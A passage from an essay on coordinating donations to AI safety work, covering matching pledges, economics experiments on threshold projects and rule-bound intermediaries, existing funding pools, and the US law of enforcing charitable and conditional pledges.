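About 4 percent of people in each group gave. The match brought in more than an ordinary appeal, but people gave less of their own money than when the lead donor gave the €60,000 outright. They seem to have relied partly on the match to achieve the same result while giving less themselves. A charity that can have the lead gift either way would therefore do better to announce it than to use it as a match.

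Epperson and Reif (2019) review many more experiments in *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*. They find that matches usually increase the total given, including the matcher's money, but that donors' own gifts rise in some experiments and fall in others.

These experiments are more relevant to MIRI's 350 donors than to a foundation considering a $1 million grant. A foundation already knows the field, so it is less likely to be impressed that Tallinn supports an institute. It may also look more closely at the matching rate, since more money is at stake.

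### Is the matching money real?

A common objection to matching is that the matcher may plan to give the money anyway. A donor who gives $1,000 to a matched campaign expects the gift to bring the charity $2,000. If the matcher would have given its $1,000 regardless, the donor's gift adds only $1,000 and the appeal has misled the donor.

SFF's match seems more real than that, because the unclaimed money stays with Tallinn if a recipient doesn't raise enough. Someone who works part-time for SFF has defended the matches on these grounds, but also guessed that MIRI would have received only slightly less if it had never asked for one. Both claims can be true, because asking for a match before the round mostly changes the form of the grant. The recipient can still lose the money once the match is announced, so a new gift at that point can release some of it.

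Even then, a gift releases extra money only if other donors wouldn't have used up the match. MIRI's donors gave almost $200,000 more than SFF would match. Someone who gave $10,000 in mid-December, when the campaign was far behind, may have thought they were adding $20,000, but MIRI would have secured the full match without them. If a donor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a dollar-for-dollar match won't be filled, they can expect each dollar they give to add about $1.30 on average.

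The value of a match also depends on what the matcher would otherwise do with the money. AI Safety Camp told its donors that SFF would otherwise hold on to the money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. If a donor thinks this other spending would do 90 percent as much good as the camp, moving a dollar of Tallinn's money to the camp adds only 10 cents of value. The donor's dollar then does $1.10 worth of good, even though the camp receives $2. For a donor who prefers Tallinn's other grants, the match is a reason not to give.

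It's also uncertain whether the match leads outsiders to give more. FAR.AI chose the lowest rate and needed about $2.9 million in outside gifts to claim its $719,000. If enough of its 2025 commitments, which topped $30 million, arrived after SFF's announcement, FAR.AI could have claimed the whole match without anyone changing their plans. The algorithm might favor institutes with secure funding, because they are more likely to claim their match in full. SFF could refuse to count planned gifts, but recipients and donors would then have a reason to hide their plans.

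The programme also has aims that don't depend on attracting new money, one of which is to defer partly to other donors on how much a recipient should get. A foundation's $1 million grant may be good evidence that an institute deserves more, even if the foundation decided on it a year earlier. GiveWell rejected a dollar-for-dollar match for Good Ventures partly to avoid giving other donors this kind of influence. SFF considers some of this influence an advantage, and the limit on each pledge keeps it from becoming too great.

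### When the other donor is a foundation

A foundation can check whether a match is real by asking the matching donor. Before giving $1 million to an institute with a $1 million match, it can ask Tallinn what he will do with the money if the institute doesn't claim it, and whether he would make up the shortfall in the next round. If he would, the match only delays his money, and the foundation's gift will displace some of his later giving.

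Once the two funders are talking, they may not need a match. They could agree to pay half each, or the foundation could fund a project that Tallinn has left out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) already makes the second option easier, because it lists what the evaluators would recommend beyond the level Tallinn funded.

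But the foundation may also learn how much Tallinn wants the institute to succeed. If he would clearly rescue it, the foundation can keep its $1 million and let him pay. A match works on a large funder only if the funder believes the matcher will otherwise withhold the money. Tallinn has some reason to withhold it, since giving in to one foundation could weaken his 28 other pledges.

A large gift can also use up a match meant for small donors. One person's $40,000 gift used up more than a third of AI Safety Camp's match. An institute that wants new supporters would do better to list its large funders as excluded sources and negotiate with them separately.

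Matching works worst when several large funders all want to match the others' gifts. Suppose Tallinn and a foundation each promise to give an institute a dollar for every dollar anyone else gives. If nobody else gives, both can keep their promises by paying nothing. If one person then gives $100, Tallinn adds $100, the foundation matches both gifts with $200, and Tallinn has to match the $200 too. The payments continue until one pledge reaches its limit. Two funders with no other donors would do better to each promise a fixed sum on condition that the other pays, which is an assurance contract.

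## Pooling money through an intermediary with binding rules

Suppose funders A and B have $5 million each, and four institutes each need $10 million to start. The institutes look equally good, and each offers a full refund if it misses its threshold. If A and B choose independently, they pick the same institute only a quarter of the time. If three funders each held a third of the money, all three would pick the same institute only one time in 16. The refunds protect the funders from losing money, but most of the time no institute opens.

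A and B could agree on a project by phone, but hundreds of new donors couldn't, and a website that shows them dozens of campaigns may make it harder for them to settle on one. They could use an intermediary, which receives money from several funders and passes it on to projects. The donors then need to agree only on who chooses the projects. But they also have to trust the intermediary with their money, and the experiments suggest that this trust depends heavily on binding rules.

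### Four projects instead of one

Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014), in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, measured how much harm extra projects can do. They put 240 participants, mostly students, at the University of Bologna into groups of four that stayed together for a 12-round game. Twelve groups played each of the game's five versions. In each round, each participant had 55 tokens, worth two points each if kept. A project succeeded if the group gave it at least 132 tokens, 60 percent of the group's total, so a group could fund only one project per round. Each member of a successful group received one point for every token in the project, plus a bonus that was usually 30 points. If a project missed the threshold, its tokens were lost.

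A student who kept all their tokens earned 110 points if no project succeeded. If all four students gave 33 tokens to the same project, each earned 206. A student who gave 33 tokens to a project that failed earned only 44. Giving 33 tokens therefore made sense only if the student saw more than a 41 percent chance that the other three would each give 33 to the same project. With four identical projects, a student who was certain that the others would all back the same one, but had no idea which, would have a 25 percent chance of choosing it and would do better to keep the tokens.

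| Projects on offer | Rounds with a funded project | First four rounds only | Average gift (tokens) | Average earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80.6% | 77.1% | 37.4 | 189 |
| Four identical | 47.9% | 27.1% | 28.3 | 143 |
| Four, one clearly better | 80.6% | 83.3% | 36.2 | 188 |
| Four identical, one featured at random | 63.2% | 62.5% | 30.2 | 166 |
| Four, one slightly worse | 37.5% | 8.3% | 27.2 | 130 |

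With four identical projects, none of the 12 groups funded anything in the first round. Many learned to coordinate later, but over the first four rounds the groups earned slightly less on average than they would have by keeping all their tokens. They also gave less in total, so scattered gifts were only part of the problem. Some students seem to have stopped giving because they expected gifts to be scattered across projects.

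The harm disappeared when one project paid a bonus of 30 points and the other three paid 20. Everyone could see which was best, and groups did as well as if it had been the only project. When the projects were identical, featuring a randomly chosen one on the screen also seems to have helped. It clearly raised success in the first four rounds, but the improvement over the whole game could be due to chance.

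In the last version, three projects paid 40 points and the fourth paid 30. The fourth was easy to agree on because it was the odd one out, and it was exactly as good as the single project that other groups funded four times in five. But students tried for the extra 10 points and kept failing to settle on the same project. They earned 59 points less per round than students who had only the single project to choose.

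Having more money didn't solve the problem either. Corazzini and colleagues gave another 48 students four times as many tokens, enough for each group to fund all four identical projects. Groups funded at least one project in 77 percent of rounds but all four in only 24 percent. They contributed 44 percent of their tokens to the projects, compared with 68 percent in groups that had only one project. This is a reason for caution about the new AI wealth, because a field with enough money for all its good projects can still leave several of them underfunded.

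None of these versions offered refunds. Corazzini and colleagues expected that refunds would make donors more persistent but that the general pattern would remain. That seems right, since donors still wouldn't know which project the others had chosen. But those who guessed wrong would get their money back and could try again, if the institute can survive until the next attempt.

Real institutes are rarely identical, and a trusted ranking could make one stand out the way the higher bonus did. The evaluator recommendations published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund might already do this for some donors. The students all agreed on which project was best because the bonuses were printed on the screen, but AI safety donors who disagree about what the field needs may each see a different project stand out.

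### Letting one person choose

Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019), in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, added an intermediary to a harder version of the game, played at Bocconi University in Milan. There were now 12 projects, four with a bonus of 30 points and eight with a bonus of 20. The computer drew a new set of four higher-bonus projects at the start of rounds 5 and 9. The tokens and the threshold were the same as in Bologna, and again there were no refunds.

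The main experiment had three versions, with 18 groups of four in each:

- In the first, students gave directly to projects.
- In the second, the computer picked one member each round as the intermediary. The other three could hand her any number of tokens, and then all four could give to projects. She could keep whatever she had received.
- The third was the same, except that she had to put everything she received into projects. She could still choose which ones.

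| | No intermediary | Intermediary, no rule | Intermediary with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a funded project | 39.4% | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Round 1 | 0% | 38.9% | 50.0% |
| Round 5 | 0% | 22.2% | 66.7% |
| Round 9 | 5.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Average gift to projects (tokens) | 24.5 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| Average earnings (points) | 133 | 128 | 162 |

An intermediary with the rule raised the success rate by 27 percentage points compared with no intermediary, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With an intermediary but no rule, average gifts fell by about a third, though this result was only marginally significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The success rate also fell, from 39.4 to 29.6 percent, but that could easily be due to chance.

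An unrestricted intermediary helped at first but did harm later. In round 1, students were willing to trust her, and their groups funded a project 39 percent of the time, while groups without an intermediary never did. Over the last four rounds, groups with an unrestricted intermediary succeeded only 18 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for groups without any intermediary. They did worse as donors lost trust in her, handing over 76 tokens on average in the first round and 21 in the last. With the rule, donors handed over 84 tokens in the first round and 71 in the last.

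The rule's advantage was greatest in rounds 1, 5 and 9, when the better projects had just changed. Groups without an intermediary then took a few rounds to find a project they could all support, and by round 12 they succeeded half the time, slightly more often than groups with the rule. AI safety funders are probably in a situation closer to round 1 than round 12, because new institutes keep appearing and a grant for a particular project may come up only once.

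### How strict the rule has to be

The intermediary starts with 55 tokens, so she can fund a project alone if the others give her 77. She earns 162 points if she funds one of the better projects and 264 if she keeps all 132 tokens. Without a rule, she does better to keep the tokens, at least if she won't meet the same donors again.

Now suppose she must pass on a share *r* of the *D* tokens she receives. Keeping as much as the rule allows earns her 2(55 + (1 − *r*)*D*) points, and funding a project earns 162 + 2(55 + *D* − 132). Funding is at least as good when

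*r* ≥ 102 / (2*D*).

The rule must make her pass on at least 66 percent when *D* is 77, but half would be enough when *D* is 102, about what successful groups handed over under the full rule. This is because she keeps her surplus tokens either way, and she loses more from failure when the forced gift is larger.

*Coordinating Donations via an Intermediary* (Abraham, Corazzini and colleagues, 2023) tested such rules with 320 participants recruited through Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. A rule requiring the intermediary to pass on 20 percent of the money still left her better off misusing it. This rule made no difference compared with having no rule, even as a signal of good intentions. An 80 percent rule, which removed the incentive to misuse the money, increased transfers to her, gifts to projects and the number of successful groups. The intermediary therefore doesn't need to give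 up all discretion, which matters because a real fund has to pay its staff.

In some sessions, Abraham and colleagues made the intermediary pay an overhead cost of 20, 35 or 50 points out of her own earnings, whatever happened to the projects. The cost didn't change whether she gained by funding a project, yet donors gave her fewer tokens and the benefit of the 80 percent rule vanished. The same thing happened when the cost was tiny. Even under a 100 percent rule, donors still trusted her less if she had to pay a cost. Abraham and colleagues suggest this was because the cost left her worse off than the donors.

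The experiment suggests that donors respond to how needy an intermediary looks as well as to what it can take from them, but it doesn't show that they will abandon any fund with a fee. The intermediary in the experiment paid the cost itself, whereas a fund normally takes its fee from the donations. The students in Milan earned 21.5 percent more with a rule-bound intermediary than with none, so on earnings alone they could have afforded a substantial fee. Lightcone Commons, for comparison, charges 5 percent.

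### When an intermediary adds little

Corazzini and colleagues ran the three Milan versions again with a single project. Groups succeeded in 53.7 percent of rounds without an intermediary, 35.6 percent with an unrestricted one and 63.9 percent with one bound by the rule. The difference between having no intermediary and having one bound by the rule could be chance. This fits the idea that an intermediary helps mainly by choosing between projects. A few foundations that have already agreed to fund one institute probably gain little by sending the money through an intermediary.

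The unrestricted intermediary also did badly here, although the students could have ignored her and given directly. Her presence may have made them less sure what the others would do. Adding an optional fund to a campaign that already works may therefore carry some risk.

Intermediaries without the rule kept some of the donors' tokens 37 percent of the time, and when they did, they usually kept all of them. But in 81 percent of these cases, the intermediary didn't have enough tokens to reach the threshold, so putting them into a project would have wasted them. The rule prevented theft but sometimes forced intermediaries to waste tokens. A real fund could avoid this waste by refunding money it can't use well.

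The experiments leave out the main reason donors use professional grantmakers, which is their expertise. The intermediary was another student who knew no more than the others about which projects were good. The computer enforced the rule perfectly, and the rule was very easy to check because each token went either to a project or to the intermediary's own account. A rule that money must go to "AI safety" leaves far more room for argument.

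### Following the richest donor

Donors can also coordinate without an intermediary by copying the richest donor. *Coordinated selection of collective action* (Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) studied groups whose members had different amounts to give and preferred different projects. The groups tended to fund the richest member's favourite. An earlier version of the paper, *The Gates Effect in Public Goods Experiments* (2021), called this tendency the Gates Effect.

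Each person seems to have expected the others to look at what the richest member wanted, which made that member's favourite the safest project to support. The rich member didn't need to persuade anyone, offer a match or give first, and the favourite wasn't a better project for the group as a whole. The rich member also paid a disproportionate share, which offset much of the advantage of getting the preferred project.

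Coefficient Giving may have a similar influence in AI safety, whether or not it wants to. Smaller donors who need partners can reasonably guess that a project Coefficient likes will raise the rest of its money, which saves a lot of negotiation. But a project Coefficient dislikes can lose both Coefficient's grant and the support of donors who assume nobody else will give.

In *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025) asked when the large donor should act. One member of each group had 76 tokens and the other three had 48 each, with the threshold again at 132. The three smaller donors could fund a project by themselves, but the large donor needed at least two of them.

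The large donor's favourite project paid that donor a bonus of 39 points and the smaller donors 27 each. The smaller donors' favourite paid them 33 each and the large donor 21. Each project's bonuses totalled 120 points, so neither was better for the group. In some groups the smaller donors had one favourite, and in others they had three equally good ones to choose from. The large donor gave first, last or at the same time as everyone else.

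Giving in turn worked better than giving at the same time. The large donor helped most by going first when the smaller donors had several favourite projects, because its gift showed them where to give. When they had a single favourite, it helped most by going last and filling the gap. In that case the smaller donors got their way whatever the order, so the richest donor's influence over the choice of project seems to depend on the others being disorganised.

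Varian's model has only one project, and a large donor who goes first can leave others to pay for it. In the experiment, those who went first didn't fully use their advantage, and the large donor paid more than the others but not excessively more. The order that produced the most successes also gave both sides their highest earnings.

For a project that needs $10 million at once, this suggests that Coefficient should announce its share early if the other donors are hundreds of Anthropic employees with no common plan. If those employees have already agreed on a project through an adviser, Coefficient might do better to promise the last few million dollars. But professional funders might exploit such a promise more than students did and leave a larger gap for Coefficient to fill.

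### Pools that already exist

AI safety has several pools, and they differ in who pays and who chooses.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million in initial commitments. The money came from the four companies and from philanthropists, including Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, was to run the fund with advice from a committee that included outside experts and people from the companies.

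The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its partners included other public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered computing. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the total had reached about £27 million, and the project had announced its first 60 grants.

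Coefficient Giving has opened its programmes to outside donors as funds for particular causes, including one for AI. A donor picks the cause, and Coefficient's staff choose the grants. This is the simplest arrangement for a newcomer, but it also gives them the least say.

Outside AI, the Audacious Project shows how much a small group can pool. In 2025, 35 donor families committed $1.03 billion to it after meeting in person. The minimum was $10 million per family, and the average was about $29 million.

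| Pool | Who pays | Who chooses the grants | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropists | A fund administrator with expert advice | More than $10 million at launch |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropists | The institute, with expert reviewers | About £27 million by February 2026 |
| Coefficient's AI fund | Outside donors, alongside Good Ventures | Coefficient's staff | $351 million committed by Coefficient in 2025, mostly from one couple |
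| Audacious Project | Wealthy families | Donors choose from a prepared list | $1.03 billion in 2025 |

None of these pools appears to have required a minimum total before opening. Each could start with whatever its first backers put in, and others could join later. The closest example of such a threshold in AI safety is still the condition Tallinn placed on his own money for Lightcone Commons.

The main constraint on these pools is their stated purpose. It is looser than the rule in Milan in one respect, because somebody has to judge whether a grant fits it. But the people who run the pools have reputations to protect and will need the same donors again. The students took turns as intermediary at random, so they had much less opportunity to build a reputation.

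The Audacious families could also have coordinated without a formal rule, since 35 families in one room can see who is giving what. The $10 million minimum keeps the group small and makes each family's contribution noticeable. The largest AI safety donors could do much the same, but an Anthropic employee with $500,000 would need to join a team or use a fund.

### What a threshold would add to a pool

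Suppose a new AI safety fund needs $1.5 million a year for staff. Staff costs would be 5 percent of its budget if it raises $30 million a year, but half if it raises only $3 million. The first donors therefore risk having much of their money go to staff costs if the fund doesn't grow.

An opening threshold of $20 million would prevent this, because costs could take at most 7.5 percent of the first year's money. It would also replace many thresholds with one, so donors would no longer have to guess which of four institutes the others preferred.

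A threshold could attract large donors who would otherwise stay out. Suppose a funder thinks the pool's grants would do only 80 percent as much good per dollar as the funder's own. Giving the pool $5 million then looks like a loss of $1 million, minus whatever the funder saves on investigating projects. But suppose the pool needs that $5 million to reach its threshold, and reaching it releases $15 million from donors who would otherwise have spent the money on things the funder doesn't value. The pool then does as much good as $16 million of the funder's own grants. Without the threshold, the other donors might give their $15 million anyway, and the funder wouldn't have this reason to join.

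A threshold wouldn't stop free-riding, and it would delay the first grants. A fund that raised $15 million but missed its threshold would have to return the money, even though it could have paid for several good teams. A threshold therefore seems hard to justify for a pool that makes many small grants, because each grant is useful by itself. An opening threshold fits better when the pool has high fixed costs or its first project is very large.

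### One evaluation instead of many

Pooling saves work for both funders and grantees. If four funders each spend 50 hours investigating an institute, they spend 200 hours on mostly the same questions, and the institute has to answer them four times. A single investigation on behalf of all four would save the funders 150 hours. Because the field has so few grantmakers, that time may be worth more than the money saved.

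The saving comes from making fewer independent judgements, and this is also the main danger. Suppose each of four funders has a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good but unusual proposal. If they decide independently, the chance that all four reject it is less than 1 percent. If they rely on one evaluator with the same error rate, it is 30 percent. The true difference is smaller, because real funders read the same research and talk to one another, so their mistakes already overlap. It still seems large enough to matter, because a rejected applicant needs other funders to apply to.

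A pool's voting rule matters almost as much. If each of five committee members independently has a 60 percent chance of liking an unusual proposal, it gets funded about 8 percent of the time when all five must agree, 68 percent with a simple majority, and 99 percent when one enthusiast is enough, as in the S-process. A pool whose backers include governments and competing companies may favor proposals that nobody objects to. Some good research will pass that test, but work that embarrasses a backer might not.

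Pools can be slow as well. The Alignment Project announced its first grants more than six months after its launch, while Coefficient has approved a large grant in under two weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because an open competition has to wait for applications and then compare them.

Pooling can also give recipients some independence from any single payer. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in an OpenAI model may feel safer with a grant from a fund backed by OpenAI, its rivals and several foundations than with a grant from OpenAI alone. How much safer depends on each backer's share. If one backer supplies 80 percent of the pool, everyone involved knows that its withdrawal would close the pool. A recipient whose whole budget comes from one pool also still depends on a single payer. An institute that wants to survive one funder's change of mind may do better with three separate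 grants than with one grant from a pool of three funders.

### Gates on research grants

Most of these rules limit what an intermediary can do with the money. A 2026 proposal would go further by attaching verifiable gates to AI safety grants, meaning conditions that somebody can check before more money goes out. This is attractive because donors in the Milan experiment gave almost twice as much when they knew the intermediary couldn't misuse the money, and a gate might give donors similar confidence in the researchers.

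The objection to such gates is that nobody can promise to discover, for example, a way to detect deception by next June. A team that has to pass a gate to get paid may choose a question whose answer it already partly knows. A careful negative result could be very useful to the field and still fail the test. In the laboratory, a token either reached the project or didn't, but two experts can disagree, possibly for years, about whether a research result is real.

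Gates on things a team controls seem more workable. A funder can check whether a team has hired the people it said it would, published its code or let outsiders repeat its tests. The conditional part of Coefficient's grant to Resolution is roughly this kind of gate. Donors can use such gates to confirm that the work they paid for is happening, but they would still need an evaluator they trust to judge whether it is any good.

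## What holds funders to a conditional pledge

In an assurance contract, funders pledge first and pay later, so the contract works only if they pay what they promised. Suppose three funders pledge $4.5 million, $3.5 million and $2 million to an institute's $10 million project. The total reaches the threshold and the institute starts hiring. If the third funder then withdraws, the institute is $2 million short after it has already begun to spend.

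The contract should settle in advance what the other two owe at that point. If the threshold counts pledges, they still have to pay $8 million toward a project that may never be finished. If it counts money received, one withdrawal releases them too, and the campaign fails. It therefore matters a lot how hard it is for the third funder to back out. The table ranks four ways to hold a funder to a pledge, from weakest to strongest.

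| What holds the funder | If the funder withdraws after the threshold is met | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Other funders trust it less, but the institute doesn't get the money | Does little once the person who promised has left or died |
| A signed promise | The institute can sue, though courts differ on when a pledge binds | Slow, and few charities want to sue a donor |
| Money on deposit | The account holder pays the institute anyway | Many new donors can't sell their shares yet |
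| Money already given under a restriction | The funder has nothing left to withdraw | Hard to get back if the campaign fails |

### Reputation

Promises between AI safety funders seem to rest largely on reputation. SFF's matching pledges aren't legally binding, for example, and the penalty for not paying a pledge on Lightcone Commons is exclusion from later rounds. In a field with a few dozen grantmakers, most would soon hear that a foundation had broken a $2 million pledge, and they would be slower to rely on its next one.

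This works on funders who expect to need the others again. It works less well when a foundation changes leaders, because the new ones may feel little shame about dropping a predecessor's pledge, and heirs may feel none. Newcomers who decide after one grant that AI safety isn't for them also have little to lose, which could become a common problem if hundreds of people start giving at once.

Having few funders makes a default less likely but more damaging. Suppose each funder has an independent 5 percent chance of not paying. The chance that everyone pays is 86 percent with three funders and 36 percent with 20. But an organiser with many small funders can guard against defaults by raising a little extra in pledges. If 22 funders each pledge $500,000 to a $10 million project, two can default without causing a shortfall, and the chance of receiving at least $10 million is about 91 percent. If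 three funders pledge the same $11 million in equal shares, a single default leaves the project almost $2.7 million short. A small group therefore has more reason to want a firmer safeguard than reputation, even though reputation works better in small groups.

### When American courts enforce a signed pledge

In the United States, a signed pledge to a charity isn't automatically binding. Courts generally enforce a promise only if the person making it gets something in return, which lawyers call consideration, and a donor usually gets nothing. State law determines the details.

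One way around the problem is promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a promise because somebody reasonably relied on it. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence judges but don't bind them, proposed going further for charities. Under section 90(2) of its Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a charitable pledge can bind the donor "without proof that the promise induced action or forbearance".

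Few courts have accepted this rule. *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* (Abely, 2022) found that only New Jersey and Iowa seemed to have adopted it without qualification. Maryland and Massachusetts still require reliance. In a 1989 Massachusetts case, a man had orally promised $25,000 to a synagogue, which included the money in its budget for renovating a storage room. The court refused to make his estate pay, partly because budgeting for the gift didn't count as relying on it.

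An institute that had only revised its budget after a successful campaign might have the same trouble, but it would be in a much better position once it had signed a lease or hired researchers because of the pledges. The funder is therefore hardest to hold to its promise in the first days after the threshold is met, and this becomes easier as the damage a withdrawal would do grows.

Another argument for enforcing threshold pledges may be that each funder promises partly in return for the others' promises. A California court accepted this argument in 1874, in a case about building a college. It held that subscribers' promises bind them when they share an aim that they can achieve only if all of them perform, which is close to a description of an assurance contract. Courts elsewhere have called the argument circular or rejected it. In 1973 a Florida court counted about eleven states that accepted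 it, including California, while New York and Massachusetts were among those that didn't. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so California's position could matter for its staff, though they would need a lawyer to check the current law.

New York's best-known case on charitable pledges shows that a pledge's wording about other donors may carry little legal weight. In June 1921 Mary Yates Johnston pledged $5,000, due thirty days after her death, to Allegheny College's $1.25 million endowment campaign. She wrote that she was pledging partly "in consideration of others subscribing". She paid $1,000 in 1923 and cancelled the pledge in 1924. After she died, the college sued her executor for the rest.

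In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown* (Cardozo, 1927), the college won by five votes to two. Johnston had asked for the gift to carry her name and pay for the education of future ministers. Cardozo reasoned that when the college accepted the first $1,000, it took on a duty to maintain the memorial. The decision rested on that duty, which was the consideration for the remaining $4,000, and not on the other subscribers. The dissenting judges thought she had simply offered a gift, and that other people's subscriptions were no consideration in law.

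An organiser in New York would therefore benefit from collecting part of each pledge at signing and promising the funder something specific in return, such as a named fellowship. The agreement could also state that the institute will hire people in reliance on the money. These steps give a court more than one reason to enforce the pledge, but they do not guarantee that it will.

Charities often don't want to sue donors in any case. In 2016 Duke University filed a claim for the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge against the estate of Aubrey McClendon, an energy executive, and then withdrew it. An institute with three or four plausible funders has even more reason to avoid suing one of them. A signed pledge may be most useful when the charity has no relationship left to protect, as with an estate, or when a programme officer needs to show new leaders what the foundation agreed to.

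### Pledges from donor-advised funds

Many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds. The donor gives money or shares to a charity called a sponsor, claims the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends grants. According to the IRS's *Notice 2017-73* (2017), the sponsor owns and controls the fund, while the donor has only "advisory privileges". Sponsors presumably follow most recommendations, but they don't have to.

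This creates a gap in an assurance contract. Suppose an Anthropic employee signs a $500,000 pledge and plans to pay it from a donor-advised fund. The money now belongs to the fund's sponsor, which hasn't signed anything. If the sponsor refuses to pay, the institute can't demand the money from it, but the employee may have to pay out of their own pocket if the pledge is enforceable.

There is also a tax problem. Donors owe a special tax if their advice leads to a grant that gives them more than an incidental benefit, and paying off a donor's personal debt might count as one. The IRS concluded that sponsors can't easily tell a binding pledge from a statement of good intentions. It therefore proposed to allow such payments, whether or not the pledge is enforceable, on three conditions:

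- The sponsor doesn't mention the pledge when it makes the grant.
- The donor gets no other benefit that is more than incidental.
- The donor doesn't try to claim another tax deduction for the grant.

The accounting firm EY (2017) noted that taxpayers could rely on these rules until further guidance came out. The charity can still treat the grant as fulfilling the pledge, but the charity itself has to match the payment to the pledge, since the sponsor can't do so in its letter.

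Refund bonuses could conflict with the second condition. The IRS didn't discuss them, but if a donor-advised fund put $500,000 into a campaign and the donor personally collected $50,000 when it failed, the payment would be hard to call incidental. Paying the bonus to the fund or to another charity would be safer.

The rules are stricter for private foundations. If a founder personally makes a legally binding pledge and their foundation pays it, the IRS ordinarily treats the payment as prohibited self-dealing. A founder who signs in their own name to make the promise more convincing could therefore prevent the foundation from keeping it, so the foundation should sign instead. An organiser who wants certainty about money in a donor-advised fund needs the fund's sponsor to sign the pledge or deposit the money.

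### A template for a conditional gift

Few people in AI safety seem to have published legal wording for conditional promises. One exception is *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, a campaign group that Greg Colbourn chose. In return, Colbourn promised to give him, or a charity of his choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment is due only if more than a billion people are alive on that date.

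The arrangement is in effect a bet on whether AI will kill most of humanity, but bruce shared a template because he thought doubts about enforceability were preventing similar deals. He added that he wasn't a lawyer and that the wording was no guarantee. The template is a deed, which may help in some places. In England, a promise in a properly made deed can bind someone who gets nothing in return, but many American states no longer give deeds this effect.

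The terms are a good model because nobody could seriously dispute whether the condition has been met, and the amounts and dates don't allow a change of mind. One party also paid in full at the start, so only the other still had a promise to keep.

An assurance contract has more parties and needs more terms. Funder 3 in the $10 million campaign might sign a deed like this:

1. **Amount:** Funder 3 will give the institute $2 million.
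2. **Condition:** The promise takes effect only if named funders sign deeds for at least $10 million in total, including this one, by 30 June.
3. **Who decides:** An independent account holder checks the deeds and tells everyone whether the total has reached the threshold.
4. **Payment:** Funder 3 pays within 14 days of that notice. Until 30 June, it can't withdraw.
5. **Default:** If another funder doesn't pay, Funder 3 still owes its $2 million, but the institute can't spend it until it has replaced the missing money. If it can't do so within 60 days, it returns the $2 million.
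6. **Law:** The deed names the state or country whose courts will settle any dispute.

The fifth term is a compromise between the two rules for counting the threshold. It gives the remaining funders time to rescue the project without forcing them to pay for half a project, but the institute has to wait up to 60 days before it can safely hire anyone.

The second term names the funders, which is practical only in a small group. Naming them prevents the institute from secretly completing its own campaign and lets each funder judge in advance whether the others are likely to pay.

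### Money on deposit

The organiser can avoid most of these legal questions by collecting the money before the deadline and having an independent party hold it in escrow. If a funder changes its mind after the campaign succeeds, the escrow holder still pays the institute unless the funder goes to court and stops the payment. With only a signed promise, the institute would have to go to court to get paid.

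The agreement also has to prevent withdrawals before the deadline. If funders can take their deposits back until the last day, nobody can be sure of the total until it is too late to respond. The holder should keep the deposits apart from its own money, so that they aren't used to pay its debts if it fails.

Deposits cost funders little. At an interest rate of 4 percent, $10 million earns $100,000 in three months, and an escrow account can pay most of that to the funders. The bigger obstacle is that many of the new donors have most of their wealth in Anthropic shares they can't sell yet. They can sign a pledge now, but requiring deposits would exclude them.

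A mixed rule might work better. The organiser could count signed pledges toward the threshold but require a deposit of, say, a quarter of each. The deposits would give the institute enough to start, and in New York they might also strengthen its claim to the rest.

### Money already given under a restriction

A pledge is most secure when the funder gives up ownership of the money in advance. Suppose Funder 3 gives its $2 million to an intermediary straight away. The intermediary may spend it on the institute only if the other $8 million arrives by 30 June, and otherwise must give it to another named project. Funder 3 can't withdraw after the threshold is met because it has already paid.

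A restriction like this binds the recipient. Cardozo wrote that Allegheny College couldn't take Johnston's money and then treat itself as free to ignore her condition. In American states the attorney general can usually enforce such restrictions. Donors often can't unless the gift agreement gives them that right, so a funder who cares about the threshold should ask for the agreement to include it.

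Naming another project to receive the money if the threshold isn't met is usually simpler than promising a refund. An American donor who has a real chance of getting the money back generally can't deduct it yet. Money in a donor-advised fund avoids this problem, because the donor has already given it up and a refund would go back to the fund's sponsor.

The restriction also makes research plans harder to change. If the institute learns something in its first month that makes the original plan pointless, it may need the donor's consent or a court's permission to change course. Consent is easy to get from three responsive funders but much harder to get from 300.

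### When the funder goes bankrupt

None of these devices fully protects an institute from a funder that runs out of money, as many AI safety groups learned when the FTX Future Fund failed. The fund launched in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million to AI safety and other causes. Its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

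Groups that had only a promise had to find the money elsewhere, and those that had already been paid might have to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, the people winding up a company can recover gifts it made in the previous two years if it was insolvent when it made them, even if the recipients did nothing wrong. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, later agreed to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

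Putting the same money into escrow or restricting its use probably wouldn't have helped, because the estate could have challenged those transfers too. A better protection is to find out where a funder's money comes from and avoid depending on one source for most of the funding.

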